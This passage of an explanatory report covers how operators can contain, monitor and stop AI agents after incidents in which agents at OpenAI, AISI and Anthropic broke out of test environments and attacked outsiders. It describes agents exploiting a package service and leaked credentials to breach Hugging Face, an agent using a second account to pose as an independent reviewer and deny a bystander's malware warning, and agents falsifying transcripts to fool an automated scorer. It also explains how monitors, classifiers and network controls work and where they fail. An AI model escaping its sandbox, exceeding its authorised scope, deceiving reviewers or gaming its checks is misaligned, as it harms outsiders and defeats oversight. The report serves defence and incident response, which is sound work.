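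| Stored copies of web pages | Also the owners of those pages | Attack the service that supplies the copies |
| No outside connection, with the model running locally | Everyone, as long as the isolation holds | Put harmful code in work that people later take out |

The NCSC grades network restrictions on a similar four-level scale, from unrestricted access to no external access with a locally hosted model. For particularly high-risk work, it recommends a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded beforehand.

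### Why blocking direct access failed at OpenAI

OpenAI's package service fetched software from the internet for agents, so that they would not have to contact public registries directly. An agent that could make the service fetch something else would therefore have internet access, even if OpenAI blocked all direct connections.

In early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, removed a credential that many workloads had shared, and restricted the kinds of request that agents could send. But the service could still reach the internet, so one more flaw was enough to let agents reach it too.

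OpenAI has since changed the design and now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through other systems. Their code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which isolate it from the underlying computer more strongly than ordinary containers do. Two independent layers of network controls surround these workloads, one at the sandbox and the other around the wider cluster of computers. Further controls are meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

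That last restriction matters because an agent may take full control of the machine it runs on, as two of OpenAI's agents did on 9 July. They could have switched off a firewall running inside that machine, so a boundary that an agent can't alter has to be enforced outside it.

Two network layers would not have helped in July if both had made an exception for the package service. The most important change is therefore probably to the supporting services, which OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing so that an agent can't use them to bypass the other controls. The NCSC similarly advises operators to separate the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI says much of its own work is still under way and gives no test results for the new design.

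Anthropic has some evidence that isolation can work. It used automated monitors to search transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found none in which a model broke out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. Models did take advantage of several misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The monitors may have missed some cases.

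### Identity and credentials

ASD recommends giving every agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and refusing access to any agent that isn't in a central register. This indirectly helps outsiders because, if a victim reports an attack, the operator can find the agent responsible and withdraw its access without shutting down the others.

OpenAI's package service shows the danger of sharing credentials. The shared credential already let agents write to the service, so they needed no software flaw to build their first message board. In June they used a flaw in how the service renewed credentials to turn the same credential into administrator access.

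Credentials should also be narrow and short-lived. ASD wants them to expire when the job is complete, and systems to check permissions at every request instead of once at startup. In one of its scenarios, a customer-support agent still relies on permissions granted at startup, and a malicious actor who has compromised one of the agent's tools uses those permissions to reach customers' accounts. For the example firm, a token that works on one public project and expires with the task would limit how many maintainers an agent could harm with it.

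Agents work fast, so even a short-lived credential may last too long. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents posted Hugging Face's live credentials on their message board 26 minutes after Hugging Face's servers first disclosed internal configuration data. A credential that lasted an hour could still have been useful to every agent that read the post.

It is safer for the agent never to hold the credential. The NCSC suggests having a proxy add it to outgoing requests, so the agent can use a service without seeing the key. Anthropic asks its testing partners to keep the keys to its models outside the sandbox. An agent can't copy or share a key it never sees, but it can still misuse the access, because the proxy will add the key to any request the proxy's rules allow. The agent must also be unable to change those rules. ASD advises against letting agents modify their own privileges.

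### Credentials that belong to strangers

Least privilege limits what an agent can do with the operator's own credentials, but not what it can do with credentials that strangers have leaked. The 14 Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset allowed changes to their owners' accounts, however few privileges OpenAI had given the agents.

OpenAI also could not have made those credentials expire. Only their owners or Hugging Face could cancel them, and they might have had little time to do so. On 9 July, agents found a leaked credential for Organization 1 in a public archive and were using it to upload files within 45 minutes.

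Egress control has to cover what least privilege can't, and it has to check more than the destination. In May, agents used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face through a web cache that OpenAI had provided for controlled access to internet content. Because the cache was an approved route, blocking other routes would not have stopped them.

An operator could go further and have its proxy remove any credential the agent supplies, adding only those the operator has issued. This would block many logins with leaked tokens, even on permitted sites. Turner's account of the NCSC advice doesn't include this measure, but a proxy that already adds credentials would need little change to do it. It wouldn't catch everything, because a guessed password in a web form is harder for a proxy to recognise than a token in its usual place. Blocking login pages on sites where the agent has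 no account would help with guessed passwords.

### Approval for actions that affect outsiders

An agent should need separate permission to publish a package, open an account, message a stranger or change public code, even on a site it is allowed to visit. These actions affect people who have not agreed to deal with the agent, and the operator often can't undo them. ASD says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

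Telling the agent to ask before publishing isn't enough, since agents sometimes ignore instructions. Instead, the agent should prepare a draft, and a separate program that holds the credential should publish it after an employee approves. The agent can't skip the approval because it has no means of publishing. The approval should cover the exact content and destination, and should lapse if the agent changes either. Later edits should need approval too, because AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

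The operator should forbid some actions outright. AISI's technical report describes how the agent used a second GitHub account to pose as an independent reviewer and endorse its own code. An employee who saw only the endorsement might well have approved it as an ordinary review. The operator can avoid relying on anyone to spot this deception by allowing its agent only one account, clearly labelled as belonging to an AI agent.

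If a quarter of the example firm's 200 daily tasks end in a pull request, and each takes three minutes to check, the firm will spend two and a half hours a day on approvals. Three minutes may also not be long enough to find well-hidden malicious code. The firm could relax the approval rule for routine replies to maintainers who have agreed to work with its agent, but it should keep checking code, which could reach thousands of users.

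Some of the checking can be automated. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines actions that need extra permissions, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it tested. Such a reviewer would be a useful extra check, but it could miss some dangerous actions, so it isn't enough for a message or package that the operator can't recall.

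ASD also suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This is risky if those agents can read one another's messages, because the Hugging Face attack spread among agents that shared a message board.

### Earlier attempts to protect outsiders

Network engineers have dealt with a version of this problem since at least 2000. In *Network Ingress Filtering*, Ferguson and Senie (2000) asked internet providers to drop customer traffic with a forged source address. Attackers used forged addresses to flood a victim without revealing where the traffic came from. The recommendation, known as BCP 38, mainly protects people outside the network that applies it.

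Ferguson and Senie accepted that the filter could break some legitimate services, including an early system for mobile devices, and that it would not stop attacks from genuine addresses. Some networks still don't filter, partly because the burden would fall on them while others got most of the benefit. An organisation deciding whether to restrict its agents has the same weak incentive.

The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, set up networks of real computers for intruders to break into, so that it could study their methods. Intruders could then use a captured computer to attack somebody else, so the project had to contain them. The project's *Know Your Enemy* (2005) calls this containment "data control" and says it always takes priority over collecting data. The project wanted to give intruders enough freedom to reveal their methods, but accepted that more freedom meant more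 risk to outsiders.

The Honeynet Project's 2002 *Definitions, Requirements, and Standards Document* required these networks to have at least two layers of data control, in case one failed, and some means of ensuring that outside systems came to no harm (O'Reilly's *Requirements* reprints this part). The 2005 paper adds that data control should "fail closed", meaning that the network blocks all outgoing traffic if a control crashes or its disk fills up. An operator can set up an agent's proxy the same way.

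As one of its methods, the Honeynet Project counted outgoing connections and blocked any beyond a limit, mainly to counter mass scanning and flooding, which need many connections. A limit like this would have cut short the scan by Anthropic's research model. It would have been much less useful against AISI's agent, which could do its damage with one pull request and a few messages.

The closest precedent is a system for studying live malware. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes six years of running infected computers that needed some internet access. Much of the malware did nothing until its controllers sent instructions, so complete isolation would have left little to study. With unrestricted access, it could have sent spam or attacked third parties.

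The researchers first blocked all outgoing traffic by diverting it to a "sink server", which accepted it without giving a meaningful reply, and studied what the malware was trying to do. They then allowed only the traffic they understood and believed safe, as narrowly as possible, and repeated the process. The malware needed little real access. In one report on a spam program called Grum, GQ allowed out 682 connections to the program's controllers and diverted 144,997 attempted email connections to an imitation mail server.

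This caution stopped attacks in 2008, when the researchers were studying Storm, a network of hijacked computers. They diverted everything except the control traffic, and found that somebody was trying to use their relays to log in to other people's servers and put malicious code on web pages. Articles at the time often said that Storm's relay computers did not themselves attack anyone, so a looser policy based on that belief would have let those attacks through.

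Even a small exception could cause trouble. While studying another spam program, Waledac, the researchers allowed one harmless test email to reach Google's mail service. Their computers soon appeared on a spam blacklist because Google recognised the program's distinctive greeting, so they stopped allowing even test emails. Kreibich and colleagues also discuss Botlab, an earlier project whose researchers stopped running new malware because they decided that a harmless-looking message might set off attacks by other infected computers.

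Two of GQ's assumptions don't hold for AI agents. Kreibich and colleagues assumed that malware could not break out of its virtual machine, but an operator of capable agents has to plan for an escape. They also expected their approach to work only while they could tell control traffic from attack traffic. A coding agent's useful and harmful traffic can look the same, because it would submit a bug fix and a malicious change to GitHub in the same way. Network rules alone therefore aren't enough, and somebody has to read what the agent tries to publish.

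### What restriction costs

The most obvious drawback of restricting an agent's access is that the agent becomes less useful. An agent that can't open a new website may miss the page that answers its question, and one that can't install a new package may write a worse substitute. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acknowledge that some work needs internet access, but their reports don't measure how much useful work the restrictions prevent.

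Restricting an agent can also make it more likely to test its limits, as happened with OpenAI's spreadsheet task. If an operator blocks a connection without providing what the task needs, an ordinary task may become impossible.

This isn't a good reason to leave the connection open, because the agent might then attack somebody directly. The operator can instead supply the necessary files in advance and give the agent a way to ask for more, such as the NCSC's proxies with manual approval. If the example firm's agent needs a new website, the proxy holds the request until an employee decides whether to allow it, so the agent can ask for access instead of looking for a way around the block.

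For organisations that test models, the main drawback of restricting access is that tests become less realistic. AISI gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. A sealed test might underestimate what a model could do with public tools and information. Models may also detect that something is missing, as some malware did in GQ. When spam programs began checking mail servers' greetings, the researchers made their imitation mail server fetch and pass on real ones. Imitating the internet well enough to convince a capable AI agent would be much harder.

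But open access can also make a test less accurate. Agents may find published answers online, as Kouremetis found in his audit of hacking tasks, so their scores partly measure how well they search. Results also become hard to reproduce. *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* (Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti) points out that malware's behaviour depends on outside computers that researchers don't control, so repeating an analysis may give a different result. The same is true of tests that let an agent use live websites. A stored collection of tools and pages is somewhat less realistic but lets every model take the same test.

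Maintenance is the easiest burden to overlook. Someone has to add new packages and security updates to a disconnected package mirror. ASD warns that outdated allowlists can let agents use resources and commands they were never meant to have. In GQ, staff time was a greater burden than equipment. One ordinary server ran the gateway for six years, but staff still developed the rules largely by hand, and the system could not automatically verify that the rules worked as intended. An operator can at least test the most important rule with little effort by trying to connect to an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run.

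### When to allow internet access

AISI and Anthropic have both tightened their rules, in different ways. AISI is adding detailed network controls to the cyber ranges where it tests agents' hacking, and staff must now justify giving agents internet access. It already used such controls in all its other evaluations, so the cyber ranges had the fewest network restrictions even though their tasks were the most dangerous. Willison was surprised that they had no restrictions at all.

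Anthropic's default for hacking tests is no internet access, apart from the connection to the model. When an outside partner's test of an unreleased model needs more access, Anthropic works with the partner to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

An operator should ask whether the test needs access, as AISI's rule requires, and whether anyone could stop the agent if it misused that access, which is the condition for Anthropic's exception. AISI had good reasons for opening the connection in July, including letting agents download tools, but nobody was watching the test with purpose-built monitoring. Even good monitoring doesn't justify a connection the task doesn't need, and AISI could have supplied many of the tools in advance.

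A justification can also go out of date. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Each approval should therefore name the model and the task, and expire when either changes.

Anthropic's default would be too strict for most office agents, which often need live information. The example firm can still apply the same reasoning to each connection. For example, its agent needs to read documentation, but stored copies will usually be enough.

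## How can an organisation notice and stop an attack by its own agent?

AISI did not notice its agents' attacks until the fourth day. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to find the break-ins its models had begun in April. All three have security teams and far more experience with agents than most operators, so a company that assumes it will notice an attack is probably too optimistic.

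### How the operators found out

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, the anonymity network. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code the agent had proposed on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

The response was fast, but the warning came late and was rather lucky, because the same monitoring might have raised no alert if the agent had not used Tor. AISI accepts that monitoring designed to watch the test in real time could have flagged or blocked the attack sooner.

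OpenAI had warnings for about eight weeks. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for machines and services that accept connections. Staff traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

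The next alert came on 5 July, after the package service crashed. Responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. On 19 July, unusual account activity set off another alert, and the next day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

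By the end of June, some people at OpenAI had most of the relevant facts, but the people who decided whether to resume the tests did not. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. One possible reason is that a port sweep during a hacking test can look like an agent doing its job.

Anthropic received no warning from its own monitoring. It began searching its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and found three incidents the next day. Until then, Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the runs had finished. Reviewing finished runs, even all of them, comes too late to stop an attack, and sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If Anthropic had reviewed one run in ten, it would have had about a 47% chance of including at least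 one of the six bad runs.

None of the three operators monitored its hacking tests as closely as such dangerous work required. OpenAI was already reading the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in its hacking test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who called closely watching agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring".

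### What each kind of monitoring can detect

An operator can watch an agent's network traffic, the machine it runs on, the accounts it uses, the commands it issues and the reasoning it writes, each of which gives a different view of an attack.

| What the operator watches | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Scans, unexpected destinations, large transfers | Harmful content sent to a permitted site |
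| The agent's machine (the host) | New programs, attempts to gain administrator control | An attack carried out entirely through websites |
| Accounts and permissions | New administrators, odd use of the operator's credentials | Strangers' credentials used on strangers' systems |
| Tool calls | The exact command, message or code, before it takes effect | Harm spread over many innocent-looking steps |
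| Written reasoning | Plans and doubts, sometimes before the agent acts | Plans the model doesn't write down |

Network monitoring raised the alerts of 27 June and 28 July, and account monitoring raised the one on 19 July. None came from examining what the agents were trying to do. Network tools are weakest against an attack like AISI's, because most traffic is encrypted and a malicious code change travels to GitHub the same way as a bug fix.

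Detection is much stronger in an environment that should have no outside traffic, because the operator can treat any connection except the one to the model as an alarm. A rule like this in Anthropic's test environments would have exposed the open internet connection the first time a model used it.

A monitor that reads tool calls can see more directly what the agent is doing, but it also needs to know what the agent is authorised to do. In a hacking test, the same commands may be part of the assignment on one server and a crime on another. Anthropic therefore asks its testing partners to give the monitor the scope of the exercise and have it check the model's thinking, actions and network activity throughout the run. The monitor can be another model or a set of fixed rules.

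An agent's written reasoning can give the earliest warning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading it can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The July transcripts support this, since many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope before they joined in. But written reasoning is becoming a less reliable signal, and an operator that rents its model may see only a summary of it. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that models' invalid justifications for their actions could make monitoring harder, so a monitor should compare the action with the scope, whatever reason the agent gives.

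### Blocking an action before it runs

After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) to monitor its own tests. It looks for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly obtain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

Ending the task, as Anthropic's classifier does, is as important as blocking the action, because an agent that can keep trying may find a way around the block. The OpenAI agent did so after it ran into the company's network controls on 9 July.

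The classifier would have been less useful in AISI's test, where the agents had permission to use the internet. That case needed a monitor that was given the test's scope and could flag a message to a real maintainer as a violation. Anthropic hasn't published how often its classifier misses an attack or stops a harmless run.

If training penalised a model each time such a classifier flagged it, the model might learn to avoid detection instead of learning to behave. Anthropic says it modified the version of the classifier used in training to avoid giving models this incentive, but doesn't describe the change.

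### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI relies more on people. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system with several stages. Detectors that need little computing power check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators use more computing power to examine the agent's available reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events.

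OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued by default.

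The two periods could add up to an hour, which is a long time for a group of fast agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, an average of about 290 an hour.

An alert followed by a human decision can work for an attack that builds up over days. But some actions, such as publishing a package or logging in with a stranger's password, do their damage at once, so the operator needs a control that acts before a person decides. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert, and eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

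Monitoring on this scale is expensive. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, though the figure varies substantially between workloads. At the same proportion, a company that spends £10,000 a month on running agents would spend about £2,000 more on monitoring. A company that rents its model can't inspect the model's internal activity, so it would need a different first stage that uses little computing power, such as fixed rules about which tool calls to check more closely.

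### Would earlier warning have prevented the break-in?

OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing, but it is OpenAI's own estimate, made after the event. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current monitor includes those improvements, it may do worse against an attack that nobody has studied.

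The estimate also covers only Hugging Face. Agents took over the Modal customer's application almost two days before the first breach at Hugging Face, so a page that came "more than a day" before that breach might have been too late for the customer.

It is even less certain that anyone would have acted on the alert. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had two weeks' warning and a largely correct account of what the agents were doing. The new monitor would have made a difference only with a rule requiring staff to stop the run, so changing the default may be worth at least as much as better detection.

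### The problem of false alarms

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, of which six ended in a break-in. Suppose a monitor catches all six but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. It will raise about 1,410 false alarms, so one alarm in 236 will be real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking them all will take 236 hours, or about six working weeks.

The same monitor would look excellent in AISI's test, where 10 of the 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions.

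| | Anthropic's July review | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 141,006 | 122 |
| Runs with a break-in (Anthropic) or unsanctioned action (AISI) | 6 | 10 |
| False alarms if the monitor wrongly flags 1% | 1,410 | About 1 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.4% | About 90% |

The two operators counted different things, but the comparison shows how much an alarm's reliability depends on where it comes from. An alarm from a capable model in a hacking test with open internet access deserves to be believed immediately, while one from an agent that has matched invoices without trouble for a year is much more likely to be a mistake.

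Organisations should still respond to alarms from safer work, but they can stop the agent before deciding what happened. If software automatically stopped every flagged run, Anthropic's hypothetical monitor would interrupt about 1% of runs by mistake, and the team can usually repeat a test. The main burden is the time people take to review alarms, which they can do after the agent has stopped. Stopping is more disruptive when the agent is doing live work, because it might leave a customer's order half finished. In that case, the operator may prefer to hold only the flagged action until somebody has looked at it.

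People should then check the alarms about the most dangerous actions first. An attempt to log in to an outsider's system, publish code or contact a stranger should come before an attempt to read a forbidden file in the sandbox, even if the first alarm is less likely to be correct. Those actions harm outsiders, who have no say in how quickly the operator responds.

A second automated check can shorten the queue. If it dismissed 95% of the 1,410 false alarms, about 70 would remain, which one person could read in a day and a half. It should use different evidence from the first check, or it may repeat the same mistakes. For example, if a model flagged a run because of the agent's reasoning, the second check could search the network log for connections outside the agent's scope.

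Tripwires can alert an organisation with hardly any false alarms, and OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. One common tripwire is a fake credential that no legitimate task requires, so any use of it suggests that an agent or an intruder is looking for access. A fake credential won't catch an agent that uses only a third party's leaked password.

Reviewers can also get used to dismissing alarms. At the 1% rate, the example firm, whose coding agent does 200 tasks a day, would get about two false alarms a day, which one employee could easily check. But if its agent attacked as rarely as Anthropic's models did, that employee would dismiss about 235 harmless alarms over nearly four months before seeing a real one. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training environments, and the company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.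 The example firm could require a written reason for each dismissal and occasionally slip in a staged attack to see whether the employee notices.

### Who can stop the agents, and how

Someone on duty needs the authority to halt an agent without first persuading the team that uses it, because that team has a deadline and will usually have an innocent explanation for what the agent is doing. OpenAI is now writing down which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must take part, and who decides to pause a run, isolate systems, notify victims or approve a restart. The triggers include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which were already known at OpenAI by 27 June.

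The decision to restart needs as much care as the decision to stop. OpenAI repaired the known faults before it resumed its tests on 7 July. That may be enough after an ordinary intrusion, but not when the same kinds of agents will get the same tasks again. Before approving a restart, somebody should be able to explain why the agents attacked, as well as how they got through.

The operator should usually cut the agent's network access first, because this protects outsiders at once and leaves the machine intact for investigators. The operator can then end the run, withdraw the agent's credentials and block access to the model. AISI stopped its test and also disabled its staff's access to its most capable models, so that nobody could cause the same problem elsewhere.

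A large operator may struggle to find everything it needs to stop. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported having shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 29 July, they found another version still in use. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt tests across the company by type of agent, task or workload. A smaller operator that gives each agent its own credentials needs little more than an up-to-date list of them.

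The example firm needs someone who can revoke the agent's access to its tools when the head of engineering is asleep, and it should practise doing this. In a drill, the firm might find that cancelling the agent's token takes two minutes but nobody on the night shift knows where to do it.

### Keeping the evidence

Responders should copy whatever the agents have made before deleting it, because it may be the only record of who else was harmed. OpenAI's agents had stored files in an account at Organization 1, and OpenAI preserved those files before removing them. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the files, which led them to contact Hugging Face on 20 July. Copies like these contain other people's secrets, so the operator should restrict who can open them.

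The operator should also store its logs where the agent can't change them. OpenAI's agents tried to alter their records to hide their cheating from the automated scorer. METR found that the agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. It also found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both this and METR's finding could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate record from the transcripts METR examined, though this isn't clear from either account. OpenAI also saw little sign that the agents meant to mislead human reviewers, but an entry falsified to fool a scorer can mislead an investigator just as easily. Investigators can check the transcript against a log that the surrounding system writes, such as a network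 gateway's record of connections.

### Finding and telling the victims

The operator's records will identify some victims by name and others only by an internet address or username. AISI partly solved this problem by contacting GitHub, which could identify the users AISI's agents had dealt with and helped notify them.

A victim needs to know when the agent was active, which accounts and addresses it used, and what it took, so they can cancel stolen credentials and search their own logs. The operator can tell them this before it understands why the attack happened. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response.

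Anthropic found its three incidents on a Friday and notified the organisations the following Monday. The delay probably made little difference to break-ins that were already weeks or months old, but a similar delay could matter a great deal if an agent had just shared live passwords.

An operator may be unable to identify every victim of its agent's attack. Anthropic, for example, could not expect to contact the owner of every system that had run its model's malicious package. It gave PyPI, the registry that had hosted the package, technical details that could help identify the attack. Publishing such details, without any victim's private data, also lets people who have never heard of the operator check their own systems.

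### Why victims need someone to contact

The victim or a bystander may notice an attack before the operator does. In AISI's case, a member of the public noticed first. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, shows that this person posted a warning on the project's page, while the agent was still running, that the proposed code contained malware. The agent read the warning and denied it, then used its second account to back up the denial.

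The bystander had found the attack and reported it in the obvious place, but the account they were talking to belonged to the attacker. AISI discovered the attack through its own alert about Tor, not through the bystander's warning. Testing the suspicious code had also briefly given the agent access to the bystander's isolated environment, so a clear way to reach AISI could have shortened the attack and spared the bystander some risk.

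Hugging Face had a similar problem on a larger scale and, according to The Decoder, had gone to the FBI. When the two companies compared notes, Hugging Face said it had found the network name of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. A clue like that is much more useful if the victim can look up who owns the name and quickly reach someone who knows what agents are running.

An operator can put a contact address on every account its agent uses and in the identifying information the agent's software sends to websites. It can also publish one on its website in security.txt, a standard file for this purpose. The address on the website matters most when an agent has hidden its identity, because the victim may still trace the attack to the company.

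A person needs to read the messages and be able to stop the agent, or call someone who can. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, told it to answer comments itself, so complaints about the agent went to the agent itself. Whoever reads the messages should also pause the agent on a credible report, without waiting for proof, because a volunteer software maintainer can't be expected to supply a forensic analysis.

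### Removing what the agents left behind

Stopping an agent doesn't remove the programs it has installed or the accounts it has created. On Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's agents had installed a program that regularly fetched new instructions from a public page, so the program could keep running after the agent that installed it had finished. Inside OpenAI's network, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and shut down six sets of running programs.

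Anything responders miss can help the next agent. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package service, and used them to regain administrator access without repeating the original attack.

The operator can clean up its own systems, but it shouldn't use stolen credentials to clean up somebody else's. That would be another unauthorised entry, this time made knowingly by people, and it could destroy the victim's evidence. The operator should work with the service concerned instead, as AISI did with GitHub.

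### Searching past runs

An operator that learns one agent has attacked an outsider should assume that others may have done so unnoticed. AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading, then began auditing its earlier tests. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, so an operator shouldn't treat a first search that finds nothing as final.

Such a search depends on old records. An operator that deletes its agents' transcripts after 30 days could not have found, in July, a break-in that happened in January. For agents that can reach outsiders, it would be sensible to keep transcripts for at least a year. Access to them should be strictly limited, because they may contain customers' data as well as evidence.

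The search should include failed attempts, such as the one on OpenAI's package service in May, because they can show which agents would attempt an attack.

### Disclosure and outside review

The three operators responded in broadly similar ways once they understood what had happened. They differed most in what alerted them and how soon.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's July review | AISI |
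|---|---|---|---|
| What led to the discovery | Alert about unusual account activity, after earlier alerts had not stopped the tests | Search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Alert about Tor traffic |
| From first known break-in or attack to discovery | 9 days | At least 12 weeks | 3 days |
| First runs stopped | The hacking test involved, after the alert of 19 July | All hacking tests, on the day the search began | All related tests, within an hour |
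| Victims contacted | Hugging Face on 20 July | 27 July, three days after discovery | GitHub and others, before publication |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |
| Outside review | By METR and Redwood Research, published 26 August | METR review planned | METR review planned |

AISI had the best response of the three, partly because it had only 122 runs to deal with. Anthropic did well to stop its tests when it only suspected a break-in. OpenAI was the fastest to go public once it knew. Its disclosure helped people beyond Hugging Face because it prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's incidents, which is a good reason to disclose an attack even when no law requires it.

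An operator's own account will tend to favour the operator, so an outsider should check it. METR and Redwood Research's review is the most detailed example so far. The researchers took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. METR says it also wanted to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting researchers in, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

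OpenAI set the limits of the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything it read dated from 7 July or later. The scope did not include the attacks on OpenAI's own network on 19 July, the company's investigation or its plans for improvement.

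The review could therefore explain a lot about the agents but very little about the people supervising them. It did not examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June, or why the team that had seen the message board in May didn't alert the people who later needed to know. OpenAI says it is still examining how it handled the early signals. An ordinary company is unlikely to get METR to investigate its coding agent, but it can ask someone outside the team that ran the agent to investigate, with access to the old alerts and permission to question whoever dismissed them.
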